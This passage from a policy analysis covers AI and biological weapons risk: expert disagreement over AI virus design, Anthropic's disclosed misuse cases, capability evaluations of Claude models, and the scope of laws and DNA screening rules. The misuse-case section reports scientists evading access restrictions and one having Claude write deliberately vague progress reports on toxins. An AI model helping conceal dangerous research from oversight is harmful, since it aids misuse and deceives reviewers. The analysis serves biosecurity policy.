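Steph Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, accepts that AI can't yet design viruses that infect humans, and that making the phages required elite scientists with excellent equipment, but she worries about how the technology is developing. Almost all modern bioterrorist attacks have used substances such as anthrax or ricin, which harm dozens of people at a time and don't spread from person to person, as new viruses could. If models could reliably produce working designs, the time and effort needed would fall sharply, and AI agents might one day operate the design tools for people who lack the expertise.

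Part of this argument would hold without any new viruses, since many known viruses are also contagious. Guerra also writes that AI models can now design viruses at least as well as nature does, but this overstates their ability, since they failed about 94% of the time. Her point about reliability is stronger, because the failure rate was one reason the phage work was so laborious.

Jason Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, gives some evidence of how quickly reliability can improve. He works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species. He estimates that the success rate for a related task, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about one in two in 2025. The 2022 rate would be too low for a small team to work with, but the 2025 rate would not. He believes that AI already outperforms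 experts at certain design tasks and lets moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. His example is a biotech company that used AI to alter a harmless virus, one that can't reproduce, so that it could deliver gene therapy to a hard-to-reach part of the body.

But Kaelber also says that AI can't invent a virus "from whole cloth", and that nobody can make one without access to the biological supply chain. He therefore expects the near-term danger to resemble that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes. The phages fit this view fairly well, as they are variations on an existing virus. His claim about moderately skilled people has less support. The company was a specialist firm, and getting a disabled virus into the right cells is much simpler than making a live one that spreads. The improvement he cites is also for single proteins, where the National Academies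 already thought AI was capable.

Wilke is the most sceptical of the three. Kaelber groups Wilke with David Bellamy, another AI specialist with experience of designing viruses, and accuses both of encouraging complacency. Wilke's best point is that progress is held back by a lack of experimental knowledge, which more computing can't supply. The phage study partly supports this, since the model had ample data on a very well-understood family of viruses and its designs still mostly failed. But the study also makes "a few decades" look overconfident, because the preprint appeared only six months after the National Academies had found no tool that could design a virus.

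All three agree that AI can't currently design a new human virus from scratch. They disagree about how fast that might change, and about modified agents, which Kaelber considers the present danger. Kaelber's position on modified agents is the best supported, though most of the evidence comes from harmless viruses and single proteins.

### The cases Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence about who wants this sort of help. It describes five cases of suspected biological misuse. All five involved working scientists, and in each case someone had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use its models.

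Three cases concerned existing viruses. The first began with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the second, a researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan and analyse work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. That project aimed to weaken a virus, but Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

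The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. Both projects had mainly medical aims and were part of state-supported programmes. In one, the researcher told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports.

None of the five was an attempt to create a new virus. The virus projects would have modified or studied known agents, and the new designs were for single molecules, which can't cause an epidemic. This is roughly what the National Academies' assessment would predict.

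Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Research on how a virus might become more dangerous can also help people make vaccines or recognise a natural threat early. The concealment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide that fact to use Claude for any purpose. The vague progress reports are harder to explain innocently, though secrecy is common in state research. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

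Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. It considers these cases evidence that state-linked scientists are using its models for such research, but not of an imminent threat.

The cases therefore support the claim that skilled, state-backed users would be among the first to seek AI's help. They are much weaker evidence that AI lets these users do something they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests about the mosquito-borne virus, though Claude later helped edit the project's write-ups. The bird flu researcher had access only to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged limited and mainly clerical. The filters did little to impede the toxin projects, because Anthropic had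 built its filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons.

### Have the models reached the novel threshold?

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2. The main evidence was that experts who worked with the model found its strategic judgement, original ideas and the reliability of its technical advice inadequate.

Anthropic says in its September report that models from 2025, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence no longer supports saying this about today's models.

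An outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but found the testing thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, the result depends heavily on which experts took part and how they questioned the model.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours for a computational design task, while the model had a budget of about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they have more computing time, so a larger budget might have produced a higher score. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

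The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had not reported any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version, but to examine other risks, such as the model acting on its own. Outside checking matters more when a conclusion rests on the private judgement of a few experts than when it rests on a test anyone could repeat. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, so the review no longer covers its newest model.

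Nor does a negative result on CB-2 cover specialised design tools such as the model behind the phages.

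## Should policy concentrate on pandemic pathogens?

Whether an agent is new does not determine whether it can spread from person to person, but people who argue about AI and biological weapons often treat the two questions as one. Smallpox is old and contagious, while a toxin designed on a computer would be new but could harm only the people exposed to it.

| | Spreads from person to person | Does not spread |
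|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Viruses that have caused epidemics | Natural toxins, and bacteria that infect only the people exposed to them |
| **New** | Designed contagious viruses | Designed toxins |

Modified agents lie between the two rows. Chemical weapons also belong in the column for agents that don't spread.

A policy of concentrating on pandemic pathogens prioritizes agents that spread, whereas the two threat models differ over whether the agents are novel. Someone who thinks AI mainly helps people obtain known agents can still want to put pandemics first, because some known agents are contagious. Existing definitions tend to combine novelty with contagiousness. For instance, Anthropic's threshold for novel agents requires harm on the scale of COVID-19, which a new toxin is unlikely to cause.

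### An invented example

One way to compare threats is by expected deaths per year, which is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average number of deaths per success. The table below uses only invented numbers to compare a known agent that doesn't spread from person to person with a novel one that does.

| Invented scenario | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
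|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known agent, no AI | 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Known agent, with AI uplift | 4 | 0.03 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Novel agent, designed with AI | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| The same, with a lower chance of success | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 million | 100 |

If novel design has a one in a hundred chance of success, it is about eight times as bad as known-agent uplift. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is a twelfth as bad. The two threats are equal at roughly one in 830. Nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened, and no experiment could ethically test it. Even for known viruses, Righetti could give only a very wide range. Two people could therefore agree on everything else in the table and still rank the threats in opposite orders.

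The 10 million deaths come from contagion and have little to do with novelty. If the known agent could also spread and kill 10 million people, the second row would come to 1.2 million expected deaths a year, far more than either estimate for the novel agent. That figure is too high, since fewer people would probably attempt such an attack and fewer would succeed. But a large death toll is a reason to worry about contagious agents, whether known or novel.

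### The case for putting pandemics first

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed argument for a pandemic focus. Its senior author is Thomas Inglesby, one of the critics of the horsepox work. The group thought that asking whether an AI tool helps with "bioweapons planning" was too vague. They wanted evaluators to ask whether a model makes it substantially easier to do work that could cause a pandemic, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. This test applies whatever the user's intentions, because a laboratory accident can start an outbreak too. Once an outbreak has begun, there may be little opportunity to stop it.

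*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) also argues on practical grounds that evaluators should begin with the worst outcomes, because testing a model for every possible biological accident or crime would take more effort than anyone has. The paper describes toxins and non-contagious pathogens as "self-limited", though still dangerous to large groups of people. A contagious agent can overwhelm hospitals, and the measures needed to contain it also do harm. The US government's 2024 policy on risky research had already set a precedent by giving its highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential.

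The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written for the US AI Safety Institute, advised evaluators to look first for two abilities, one involving known agents and the other new ones. The first is making it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and the second is making it easier to create new variants or wholly new agents. Both count only if the result could start a pandemic. The Center also advised the institute to remove the word "novel" from its definition of chemical and biological AI models. All such models learn from existing biology, so it is hard to say when a design is new, and the Center saw no reason why anyone should have to prove that it is.

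Pannu and her colleagues acknowledge that their priority departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to common, less serious accidents. Their argument is most open to challenge on this point, because whether an attack is self-limited affects how many people it kills but not how often such attacks happen. As Guerra pointed out, almost all modern bioterrorists have used agents that don't spread. A focus on pandemics is right if the extra deaths outweigh the lower frequency, and the invented example shows how easily either can outweigh the other.

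Still, their recommendation is about what to test first, mainly in models trained on biological data. It doesn't imply that a law should ignore everything else.

### The case for a wider scope

California's SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models, is much broader. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), one way a model can do this is by giving someone expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition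 doesn't distinguish between known and new agents, or between agents that spread and those that don't.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended it in a California State Senate press release by quoting an expert report, which found growing evidence that AI models add to the risk of novices obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Newsom had commissioned the report, which Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). RAND researchers Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) also group the four kinds of weapon together in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, warning that AI could give both states and other groups more sophisticated versions. The grouping is practical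 for defence planners because the same programmes often have to prepare for all four.

A better argument for a broad scope is that it can be cheap. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that it doesn't require them to reduce the risks they find. Adding chemical weapons to a disclosure duty costs a company little, but adding them to a programme of expensive laboratory trials would cost much more and might take specialists away from pandemic work. A narrow scope therefore makes more sense for demanding duties than for light ones.

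### How far does each threat model support each scope?

Known-agent uplift gives some support to the wider scope. If AI mainly helps people with little skill, they are presumably most likely to succeed with the easier agents, which include toxins and other agents that don't spread. But the best evidence, including the Boston trial and Righetti's estimate, is about viruses. Nobody has published a comparable trial for toxins or chemical weapons, so the case for including them relies more on past attacks than on measured uplift.

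Novel-agent design fits a pandemic focus better, since the main fear is a contagious agent worse than any in nature. But AI is currently better at designing agents that don't spread. The National Academies found in 2025 that AI tools could already design toxins but not new viruses, and the bacteriophage study has only partly changed that. Concentrating on pandemic viruses would therefore mean giving the worst possible outcome priority over toxins, which the tools can already design.

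Neither threat model determines whether policy should concentrate on pandemic pathogens. Under either model, pandemic potential is a sensible basis for deciding where to assign scarce experts, but it is a weak reason to leave other weapons out of rules that are easy to extend, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with them.

### Different tools for known and new agents

The choice between the models matters more for the kind of rule that governments and companies adopt. Governments have traditionally controlled dangerous agents by listing them. Pannu and her colleagues accept that lists are clear, easy to follow, and still useful for export controls and for limiting access to whole organisms. They object to using lists to evaluate AI, because a list can't account for new technology and may make people feel safer than they are. The horsepox case showed that lists can also miss known agents.

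The alternative is to regulate by function, meaning what work or a model would make possible. A function-based rule might require review of any experiment likely to make a pathogen spread more easily, whatever the organism, so it can apply to an agent that nobody has yet named. It is harder to administer because someone has to judge what an experiment or design is likely to do, and experts may disagree.

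Safeguards on chatbots are best suited to preventing known-agent uplift, because the company runs the model, knows roughly which subjects are dangerous and can refuse to help. These safeguards are less useful against new designs, partly because a dangerous request may resemble ordinary research and partly because many design tools don't run on a company's servers.

One proposal for those tools is to control the data. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report from August, whose lead author is Guerra, that recommends nine measures. Guerra told Owens that drug companies already restrict much of their biological data, and that open tools and data, including those from universities, are more worrying. Guerra favours tiers of access, which would keep most data public and let only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse.

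Some evidence suggests that this could work without doing much damage to science. According to the Johns Hopkins submission, the developers of the protein model ESM3 compared versions trained with and without sequences related to potentially worrying viral proteins. Leaving the sequences out could make the model worse at predictions about viral proteins, but it did not unduly affect performance on other proteins. That is encouraging for protein design in general, but less so for vaccine researchers, who need good predictions about viruses. Tiered access is meant for them, and how much it helps would depend on how quickly they could get approval.

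Pannu and her colleagues also worried that academics who voluntarily withhold data from a model are under pressure to publish, and that other groups don't have to follow the same practice. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis, which is reasonable because they work so differently.

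### Gene synthesis screening

As Sandbrink argued, gene synthesis screening is useful under both models because both old and new designs have to be made into DNA, though checking orders against a list works less well for designs that resemble nothing on it.

The US government replaced its 2024 screening framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, maintain a list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern, and test the screening systems. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the policy's main limitation is that it applies only to buyers with federal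 research money. It would not have covered the privately funded horsepox project either.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would extend screening to the whole market by making it mandatory for companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States. The bill combines several of the approaches in this debate. It is based on a list, but it would give priority to sequences that could create pathogens with pandemic potential. NIST would also write guidelines for deciding whether a new sequence belongs on the list, and would research models that predict what a sequence does. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), whose priorities the bill closely follows, welcomed it in February.

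Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers might adopt US standards to keep their access to the American market. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures. Pannu and her colleagues still considered screening critical but insufficient, because some countries and groups will not comply, and they too can obtain published designs.

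### Which weapons do the rules cover?

Another federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), closely follows SB 53 but also covers cyber weapons. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and LegiScan (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its proposals for government, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Chemical weapons are not on the list, although Anthropic's own safety thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which includes chemical weapons. But the duties to test models and publish the results apply to the four named risks, so a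 developer could comply without testing for chemical weapons.

Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term, but it gives no specific reason for omitting chemical weapons. A possible reason is that, as Anthropic argues, biological threats are unique because a released agent reproduces, spreads between people and evolves. This argument applies to pandemic pathogens but not to toxins, which Anthropic also includes in its biological category.

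| Rule or proposal | Status | Weapons covered | Treatment of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's thresholds | In use | Chemical and biological | A separate threshold |
| OpenAI's levels | Apparently still in use | Chemical and biological | Mostly at the higher level |
| SB 53 | California law | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Same as known agents |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | As SB 53, plus cyber | Same as known agents |
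| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Biological and cyber | Same as known agents in testing; DNA screening for "known or predicted hazards" |
| US screening policy | Issued in November 2026 | Dangerous pathogens and toxins | A list and an algorithm |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Senate bill | Listed sequences, with pandemic potential first | Guidelines for judging new sequences |

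Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public, and the FRONTIER Act does the same. This matters most for known agents, because a great deal about them is public. The FRONTIER Act excludes information available elsewhere in "a substantially similar form", so it would not cover a chatbot that only repeated a textbook. It probably would cover advice fitted to one person's failed experiment, which is the kind of help Sandbrink and Anthropic expect to matter.

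Anthropic's framework also includes defences that are useful regardless of who is right about novelty. It recommends disease surveillance that can detect pathogens without being targeted at specific ones, stockpiles of reusable respirators, and buildings in which airborne diseases spread less easily. These would help against natural outbreaks as well as known and new weapons. This is a practical advantage of focusing on pandemics, since the same defences do little against a toxin in food or a chemical attack.

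The proposals have a larger gap for design tools. The FRONTIER Act applies to general models trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic's framework sets a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵, but covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university laboratory that released a powerful genome model would almost certainly fall outside both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, and neither proposal would restore the requirement.
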